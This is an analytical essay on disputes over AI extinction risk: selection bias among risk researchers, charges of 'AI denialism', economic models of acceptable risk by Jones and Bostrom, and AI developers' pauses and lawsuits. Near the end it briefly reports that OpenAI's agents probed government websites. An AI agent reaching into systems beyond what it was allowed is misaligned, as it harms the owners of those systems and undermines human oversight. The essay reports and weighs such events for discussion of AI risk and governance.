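Agreement among risk researchers is also hard to interpret because people who find the danger implausible rarely spend their careers on it. The economist Philip Trammell explains this problem in his essay "But Have They Engaged with the Arguments?", and Noosphere89 (2025) quotes the core of it in a post of the same name on the forum LessWrong.

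Trammell imagines people encountering an unusual claim, such as that AI safety research is the best use of charitable money, or that Sikhism is true. They hear a first round of arguments. How convincing each person finds the arguments depends on their real strength plus some random error. The unconvinced lose interest and leave, and the others stay for the next round.

Suppose 1,000 AI researchers start listening to a five-step case for AI risk. Each step has an 80 percent chance of convincing a listener, and anyone who rejects a step also rejects the conclusion and stops listening.

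| Step | Hear it | Accept it | Reject it and leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 800 | 200 |
| 2 | 800 | 640 | 160 |
| 3 | 640 | 512 | 128 |
| 4 | 512 | 410 | 102 |
| 5 | 410 | 328 | 82 |

Of the 410 people who heard the whole case, 328 believe it, so a survey would find that 80 percent of those who know all the arguments accept the conclusion. But if all 1,000 had had to listen to the end, only 33 percent would have believed it. The 328 are also the people most likely to become risk researchers, so agreement within that profession would be nearly complete.

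Trammell finds a further effect more disturbing. Each of the 672 doubters rejected a step that four in five listeners accept. To the believers, each sceptic therefore seems to have got an easy step wrong, even though most people reject at least one. This may be part of why Russell found so many of his colleagues' objections weak.

Selection of this kind doesn't show that the case for AI risk is wrong. Few creationists finish a doctorate in evolutionary biology, and evolution is still true. But biologists can point to fossils and antibiotic-resistant bacteria, which are evidence regardless of who chose to study them. People who warn of extinction have much less such evidence. The selection problem is therefore a reason to give less weight to what risk researchers believe, but not to their arguments.

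Readers of the LessWrong post drew different conclusions from the point. Raemon became more worried over four years, partly from reading the critics, who seemed not to understand the main arguments. Noosphere89 accepts that bad criticism is some evidence for a claim but thinks it can't be much, because the filter is so strong. 1a3orn suggests that a movement can even benefit from weak opening arguments or rude leaders, because its critics give up early and never attack the rest of its arguments. Scammers exploit the same effect when they open emails with an implausible story, so that only gullible people reply. 1a3orn adds that belief systems can end up this way even if their members don't intend it.

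A better test would make people hear both sides whether or not they were interested. The forecasting tournament that Karger's team ran in 2022 came fairly close. Superforecasters exchanged arguments with specialists in existential risk, but the specialists did not persuade them. The superforecasters may have been wrong, but they had engaged with the arguments.

The people who build AI are also self-selected, since someone who thinks that advanced AI will probably kill everyone has an obvious reason to choose other work. The two groups are therefore likely to err in opposite directions, and asking both is better than trusting either alone.

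### Explanations by motive

Calling someone a denialist also suggests that something other than evidence explains their view. Russell suspects tribalism, an instinct "to circle the wagons" when AI seems to be under attack. He finds it odd that researchers would defend their field by saying it will never reach its goals.

Yampolskiy emphasises money. He quotes the novelist Upton Sinclair's remark that it is hard to make a man understand something if his salary depends on not understanding it. AI researchers have careers, grants and stock options that depend on unobstructed development, and they may fear that any concession will lead to regulation or a ban. Yampolskiy's one piece of direct evidence is that some senior researchers contacted him and Federico Pistono after the two published a paper on how someone might deliberately build a malevolent AI. The researchers were worried about the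 paper's possible effect on the development and funding of AI research.

Baum suggests a less obvious motive in another 2018 paper, which Yampolskiy quotes. People are more receptive to threatening information when they feel secure in their own worth, and the prospect of machines that outperform humans at everything may make them feel less secure. Some may therefore reject information about superintelligence even if it is true.

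These motives would explain different views. Hurt pride might lead someone to doubt that machines will ever surpass people, but it can't explain LeCun's view, because he has no doubt that they will. Money best explains the combination that Russell criticises, because a company gains when customers expect great things of AI and regulators aren't worried about catastrophe. Krueger's explanation, a history of disappointed hopes, doesn't require a bad motive.

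None of them shows that the sceptics are wrong. If an executive would call AI safe whether or not it was, his saying so is not evidence either way. His arguments have to be judged separately. Whether LeCun's guardrails would restrain a machine does not depend on who paid for his research.

Risk researchers can also be suspected of similar motives. Their salaries and grants depend on the danger seeming serious. They have their own tribe, and believing that they are helping to save humanity must be good for their self-worth. Yampolskiy acknowledges that he would gain if his field flourished, and adds that as a human being he would also gain from not being exterminated. AI companies have far more money at stake than the charities that warn about them, so their reassurances deserve closer checking, but it is the evidence that has to be checked rather than the motives. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy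 begin their survey by promising to "implicitly reveal the motivations of these critics", but later say that they cannot in good faith comment on whether any sceptic has an ulterior motive. They should have kept to the later position throughout.

### Denying AI's abilities

In the winter of 2025–26 the word became the subject of a separate dispute. Louis Rosenberg, the chief executive of Unanimous AI, published *The rise of AI denialism* in Big Think, complaining about people who think that AI has stalled, that its output is "slop" and that the boom is just another bubble. He cited the abilities of Google's Gemini 3, released that November, as the latest proof that they were wrong. In his view, society was entering denial, the first stage of grief, because people might soon lose their "cognitive supremacy" to machines. He also wrote of a "collective state of AI denial" in VentureBeat's *AI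 denial is becoming an enterprise risk*.

Emily Bender, a computational linguist and co-author with Alex Hanna of *The AI Con*, replied on January 13 in *Resistance Isn't Denialism* (Bender, 2026). She called Rosenberg's essay "shoddy and lazy" for arguing with unnamed pundits and influencers. She objected that "denialism" portrays critics of AI as frightened, badly informed or wishful, when, in her view, they are deliberately fighting the industry. She made a similar complaint about Ethan Mollick, a business school professor, who had said on a podcast that critics who call AI a scam take no part in discussing how to reduce its harms. Bender considers herself part of that discussion, and wants it to be about labour, data and the power of technology companies. She rejects the assumptions that "boosters" and "doomers" share, including that AI is a single thing and that it is inevitable.

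Mind Matters' *Heavens! Are You an AI Denialist?* (2026) attacked the word itself as a way to avoid dealing with another person's views: "You just point, declare victory, and move on." Mind Matters belongs to the Discovery Institute, which promotes intelligent design, a close relative of the creationism on Diethelm and McKee's list. So it has its own reasons to dislike the word, but the objection is still a good one. Rosenberg attributes the skeptics' view to grief, but their motives can't show that the boom isn't a bubble.

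Rosenberg has better evidence about AI's abilities than Yampolskiy has about extinction, because people can test what today's systems do. The political scientist Yascha Mounk also writes of "AI denialism". In *The Peculiar Persistence of the AI Denialists*, he describes three forms of it: claims that AI is incompetent, that it is a mere "stochastic parrot" which repeats patterns in human language, and that it will have little effect on the economy. He considers the first claim plainly false, and it is very hard to defend now that AI agents can finish a day's programming unaided. The economic forecast is easier to defend, since Narayanan and Kapoor have serious reasons for expecting the effects to be slow. Bender's objections to how companies make and sell AI would apply even if the systems worked perfectly.

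Rosenberg and Mounk are therefore accusing people of underestimating AI's power, which is different from denying its risk. Huang clearly does not underestimate AI's power. Rosenberg and Mounk also take the danger seriously themselves. Rosenberg says that denial makes it harder to prepare for AI's risks, and Mounk thinks that AI could "make obsolete the human race".

The two accusations can still overlap. The AI100 panel of 2016 doubted that superhuman machines were possible, and Russell's driver who expects to run out of petrol stands for someone who denies AI's power in order to deny its danger. But people who doubt AI's power, such as Jordan, escape the charge of inconsistency. If Rosenberg persuaded Jordan that machines were about to overtake people, Jordan would lose his main reason for calm and need another to avoid Russell's charge.

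## Warning of extinction while building AI

Several leaders of AI companies face the opposite charge to the one made against LeCun and Huang. They say that AI might end humanity, but they also promise that it will do enormous good, and they build it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in 2025 that AI's future had a one in four chance of going "really, really badly". Critics conclude that these leaders either don't believe their own warnings, or do believe them and should stop building AI.

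### Warnings as an industry strategy

Gebru takes the first view. According to Swoboda and colleagues, she questions the credibility of people who switch from praising AI's potential to warning of its dangers. Switching isn't suspicious in itself. Hinton left Google in 2023 mainly so that he could criticise the company freely, as someone might after an honest change of mind. Her doubt is more reasonable when someone warns of AI's dangers while continuing to sell it.

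Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, suggests that AI executives play up the danger of their products, whereas the tobacco and nuclear industries played it down. On this account, warnings about the end of civilisation might serve to make discrimination and deepfakes look minor, and to persuade people that only those who built the machines can control them.

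Kayser-Bril, who works for the European watchdog AlgorithmWatch, points out that none of the executives who signed the March 2023 pause letter, including Elon Musk, observed the pause. That September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the extinction warning and seconds later praised voluntary rules that American AI companies had designed. A few months later, she pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act.

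These events fit the theory, but they are also what we would expect if executives were truly worried and didn't want to fall behind by pausing alone. The theory explains the origin of the warnings less well. Sam Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" in February 2015, before he co-founded OpenAI and years before anyone drafted the AI Act. Warnings may have attracted money even then. Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *Making Sense of the Death Race*, suspect that talk of a world-ending technology could bring an executive tens of millions of dollars from worried funders. An executive could still sincerely believe a warning that brought in money.

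### The leaders' words in court

Other critics take the warnings at face value. On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new models, as Swenson (2026) reports in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. The nonprofits accuse the companies of breaking California's unfair competition law by endangering public health and interfering with other people's computer systems.

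Much of the opening argument in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) consists of quotations from the defendants. Altman said in 2015 that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", and that in the meantime there would be great companies. Musk compared developing AI to "summoning the demon". Even Zuckerberg, who once accused AI's critics of arguing against safer cars, has written that we need to keep control of superintelligence so that it doesn't endanger us. The plaintiffs also cite Anthropic's amended share prospectus, which warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. That passage is weaker evidence of what the company's leaders believe, because companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

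The plaintiffs and Kayser-Bril both want to restrain the AI companies, but their arguments are hard to combine. The plaintiffs write that the companies are "not wrong" about the danger, and accurate warnings would hardly be a diversion from the real problem. If the warnings are mere propaganda, though, they are poor evidence that the products could kill everyone. The lawsuit also shows that a company's warnings can be used against it in court. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) describes similar demands from state governments. Florida has asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and eight other states want to stop it from building self-improving AI unless it can ensure that the models share human values.

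### Coherent beliefs and defensible gambles

Amodei's beliefs are coherent, like those of any moderate optimist who still sees a serious risk. Hope and fear about AI even tend to go together. The economist Charles Jones observes that AI seems most likely to threaten humanity in the same circumstances where it would raise living standards the most. In SIEPR's *What point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise*, he says AI could matter more than electricity and be more dangerous than nuclear weapons.

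But coherent beliefs don't make an action defensible. A drunk driver may correctly believe that he will probably get home without hurting anyone, and still be wrong to drive. Whether people who hold Amodei's beliefs should build AI depends on how much good they expect it to do, how much risk that good is worth, and whether their own work raises or lowers the risk.

### Jones's stopping rule

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how long a society that cared equally about all its members should go on using a dangerous AI. Each year of use raises everyone's consumption at a rate *g* and carries a risk *δ* of human extinction. After *T* years, consumption is e^(*gT*) times its initial level, and the chance that humanity has survived is e^(−*δT*).

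To compare the gain with the risk, Jones measures the value of a year of life in years of consumption and calls it *v*. In American estimates, the life of a 40-year-old with 40 years left is worth about $10 million, or $250,000 a year. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so *v* is about 6. One more year of AI brings an expected loss of life worth *δ* × *v* and a consumption gain of *g*. Society should therefore continue while *v* is less than *g*/*δ* and stop when the two are equal.

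Suppose *g* is 10 percent and *δ* is 1 percent. In the first year, the expected loss is 1 percent × 6, or 6 percent of a year's consumption, and the gain is 10 percent, so the risk is worth taking. But as people get richer, extra money matters less to them and staying alive matters more. They should stop taking the risk when *v* reaches 10.

How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra money loses its value, which economists describe with *γ*. If *γ* is 1, wellbeing rises with the logarithm of consumption, so every doubling of consumption adds the same amount. Then *v* = 6 + ln *c*, where *c* is consumption as a multiple of today's. *v* reaches 10 when ln *c* is 4, or when people consume about 55 times as much as today. At 10 percent growth this takes 40 years, and the chance of extinction in that time is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33 percent.

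If *γ* is 2, then *v* = 7*c* − 1, so *v* reaches 10 when *c* is 11/7, or about 1.57. Reaching that *c* takes only 4.5 years and carries a 4 percent chance of extinction.

| | *γ* = 1 | *γ* = 2 | *γ* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption when society stops | 55 times today's | 1.57 times | 1.27 times |
| Years of using the AI | 40 | 4.5 | 2.4 |
| Chance of extinction | 33% | 4% | 2% |

The results differ so much because wellbeing has a ceiling when *γ* is above 1. With *γ* at 2, wellbeing equals 7 − 1/*c*, which is 6 today and cannot exceed 7. Even unlimited wealth would make life only a sixth better, and few people would risk extinction for that. Logarithmic wellbeing has no ceiling, so the gamble stays attractive for much longer.

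The answer is just as sensitive to the risk. If *δ* is 2 percent instead of 1, *g*/*δ* is 5, which is below 6, and society should never start. Jones says both risk figures are "completely made up", and he chose a very high growth rate to give AI the benefit of the doubt. A developer therefore can't use the model to decide how much risk is acceptable. But the model shows that great wealth is a poor justification for a serious risk of extinction, unless people go on valuing money far more than economists usually assume.

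### What longer lives change

The prospect of cures is a better reason to accept the risk than the prospect of wealth. In a second version of the model, society takes the whole risk once, at the start, and then consumption grows at 10 percent a year instead of 2. With *γ* at 2, the gamble is worth taking only if the risk is below 4.9 percent. If AI also halves the death rate, so that people live 200 years on average instead of 100, the limit rises to 29 percent. Without longer lives, even infinite wealth would raise the limit only to 7.1 percent. Extra years of life aren't limited by the ceiling on wellbeing that extra wealth soon approaches.

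Amodei's one in four is just under the 29 percent limit. This gives some support to a developer who believes in both the danger and a revolution in medicine, but the comparison has several problems. Amodei's bad outcomes presumably include some that fall short of extinction, which would make the gamble look better. But Jones treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of people. He notes that many people think extinction is worse, and that this would lower the limits.

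Caring more about the distant future can raise or lower the limit. In Jones's infinite-wealth case, giving the future more weight lowers the limit from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if lives stay the same length, because there is more to lose. If AI halves the death rate, the same change raises the limit from about 30 to 91 percent, because all the later generations live longer too. A result that depends this much on one assumption is a weak justification for building AI.

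Jones also leaves out the option of waiting while researchers make the AI safer. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, extends the model to include pauses, and a later correction to the code showed that pausing is sometimes the best choice.

Finally, the model describes a society choosing for everyone, and a company is not in that position. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* found that a risk of a few percent could be rational for humanity to take, but that selfish people who value their own survival should accept an even higher risk. So a founder's willingness to risk his own life is weak evidence that other people should let him risk theirs.

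### Bostrom's risky operation

Bostrom, whose *Superintelligence* did much to spread the worry about extinction, now argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that even a high risk may be worth taking. He considers only the interests of people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 more years. Launching it at once would lengthen the average life if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, where *x* is the chance that it kills everyone. This is true for any risk below about 97 percent. If success brought only 20 extra years, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33 percent.

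Bostrom compares building advanced AI to risky heart surgery for a patient who will otherwise die, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette. But a sensible patient may wait for a better surgeon. With 40 years left on average, people have roughly a 1 in 40 chance of dying during each year of delay. A year's wait is therefore worthwhile if it lowers a 25 percent risk from AI to below about 23 percent, since a 97.5 percent chance of surviving the year times a 77 percent chance of surviving AI is about 75 percent, the same as without waiting. In many of Bostrom's fuller models, it is best to reach artificial general intelligence quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before deploying it, because researchers learn most about safety once they have the real system to study.

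The surgery comparison is clearly flawed because a surgical patient consents. Bostrom recognises that the old and the sick have reason to want superintelligence sooner than the young and healthy do, but no company has asked any of them. He also leaves out everyone who might be born later, though he notes that his own 2003 work showed that counting future generations can justify very long delays. When he posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on a forum, he stressed that a complete answer would have to include other important factors, so it would be a mistake to cite the 97 percent as his verdict on what developers should do.

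### The builders' defence

Jones and Bostrom mostly ask what humanity should do, but Amodei can't make that choice for everyone. If Anthropic closed, its rivals would keep building AI. He defends building it by arguing that a careful developer makes the world safer than it would be if only careless ones remained.

Dario Amodei has argued at length for both AI's benefits and its danger. In an October 2024 essay, "Machines of Loving Grace", he predicted that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10. In January 2026 he published "The Adolescence of Technology", a 20,000-word essay on the risks. In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, Kahn (2026) thought the essay more valuable for its remedies than for its warnings.

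In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explains why he builds AI while warning of its dangers. He began as a biologist hoping to find treatments for major diseases, and moved into AI in 2014 because he thought it would eventually do the most to speed up that work. He objects to thinking of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds of disaster, which is how Jones models it. Amodei thinks the odds depend on how carefully people build and govern AI, and that the right choices can make the risks "very small".

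Amodei calls his strategy a "Race to the Top". Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, which attracts recruits, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was why. Those companies then become more interested in the practice. He admits that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

That admission matters because a careful company can make the world more dangerous even if it is much safer than its rivals. Suppose, using invented numbers, that without the careful company, whoever builds powerful AI first has a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The careful company has a 30 percent chance of getting there first, and would then run only a 10 percent risk. If its presence doesn't affect its rivals, the total risk falls to 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 20, or 17 percent. If the rivals copy its methods and their risk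 falls to 15 percent, the total is 13.5 percent. But if the extra competition makes them hurry and their risk rises to 25 percent, the total is 20.5 percent, which is higher than it would be without the careful company.

Amodei believes Anthropic's record supports the hopeful version. But nobody can observe a world without Anthropic, and his examples of rivals copying good practices don't show how much Anthropic sped those rivals up. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei mostly asserts, rather than argues, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

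### A six-week delay

In the same essay, published on November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. He said no incident had prompted the decision. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from advancing its models to work such as alignment. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that it paused the general release of new advanced models.

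*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, disagree. Their median estimate, reported in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), is that the pretraining pause postpones dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, though they think this is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the pause.

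The forecasters expect more from waiting periods, in which a company can't use a new model to help develop more capable ones. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait. They think keeping this up throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. The 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei wants the law to require would delay it by about two months.

Two or three days is a fair estimate of how much the training delay slows AI down, but the delay also had other purposes. Six weeks of security work could keep a dangerous model from being stolen, even if it arrived almost on schedule. Whether the delay was worthwhile depends on what Anthropic's staff achieve in that time, which outsiders can't yet judge.

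OpenAI has also paused training, but in response to problems. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited the break-in at Hugging Face and early evidence that a coming model might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. OpenAI paused again in September after the discovery that its agents had probed government sites. This was its second pause in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. Stopping after an incident is better than carrying on, but a company that cared only about its reputation might also stop.

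### How the defence can drive the race

Every developer can defend building AI by saying that others are building it too. If five companies each build AI because they consider themselves the most careful, at least four of them are mistaken, and together they have created the race that each uses as its excuse. Yudkowsky and Soares describe similar reasoning in individuals: a researcher at OpenAI may think that the world is doomed whether or not they work there, so they might as well take the salary. Musk said in 2025 that he had dragged his feet on AI until he realised it was happening anyway, and that he would "rather be a participant" than a spectator.

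Yudkowsky and Soares don't think such calculations explain most of what the builders do. They put more weight on a culture that has got used to extreme risk. Amodei once gave a 10 to 25 percent chance of something going "quite catastrophically wrong" for civilisation, and added that this left a 75 to 90 percent chance that everything would be fine. Structural engineers aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance that a bridge will seriously fail in 50 years. Amodei's figures are at least 10,000 times higher, and a bridge failure would kill far fewer people. He could answer that leaving AI unbuilt, unlike leaving a bridge unbuilt, would leave millions of people to die of disease. But engineers who expected a bridge to fail would redesign it before letting anyone across, even if the town badly needed it.

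Yudkowsky and Soares also suspect that many builders don't feel the danger they describe. They apply the economist Bryan Caplan's phrase "missing mood" to remarks like Altman's about great companies, which contain no grief or horror. This is a guess, and calm is weak evidence of disbelief, since surgeons are often calm too. Yudkowsky and Soares have a better objection to the argument that China would otherwise build the AI first. They write that someone who thought both outcomes horrible would at least raise the idea of a treaty.

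That objection has less force against Amodei now, because he wants the United States to coordinate with China on AI safety while keeping its controls on chip exports. But Lifland notes that Amodei mentions international coordination sparingly. The AI Futures Project thinks it would take many years of slower progress to make the risk very small, and America's lead over China is much shorter than that. The group would pause AI research as soon as possible, try very hard to negotiate a slowdown with China, and resume only if the talks failed.

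### What serious conduct would look like

Developers can issue warnings without giving anything up, so warnings reveal little about what they believe. Sacrifices reveal more. Anthropic's delay and its transfer of staff involve some sacrifice, though the company can afford it. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that the company had raised $81 billion on the stock market less than two weeks earlier. Amodei also argues that responsible practices attract talented staff and sometimes customers, which makes even sacrifices harder to interpret. Sacrifices that bring a company no such reward are therefore the best evidence of what it believes.

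A developer who takes the risk seriously would also say in advance what would make it stop. Amodei writes that if Anthropic came to believe that AI could not be built safely, "we would stop". CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes him as saying that he could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied" with progress by January. Both promises leave the company to judge itself while under commercial pressure to continue. They would be more convincing if the company published which test results would halt training and let outsiders check the results. Bostrom similarly argues that safety tests are valuable only if the people in charge are willing to let the results change their decisions.

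Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators who have roughly the same access as employees, and Amodei wants the law to require every leading developer to do the same. He also wants governments to be able to block the training of models that are too dangerous. A company that expected to ignore its own warnings would have little reason to ask for these rules unless it thought they would hurt its rivals more.

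The best test of the builders' defence is whether a developer would agree to stop if its rivals verifiably stopped too. Someone who builds AI only because others will build it worse should welcome such an agreement and work hard to bring it about. Amodei rejects a pause as "undesirable" as well as infeasible, partly because he doesn't want to lose the benefits. His rivals are therefore only part of his reason for building AI, and he also has to justify the risk to the people whose lives are at stake.
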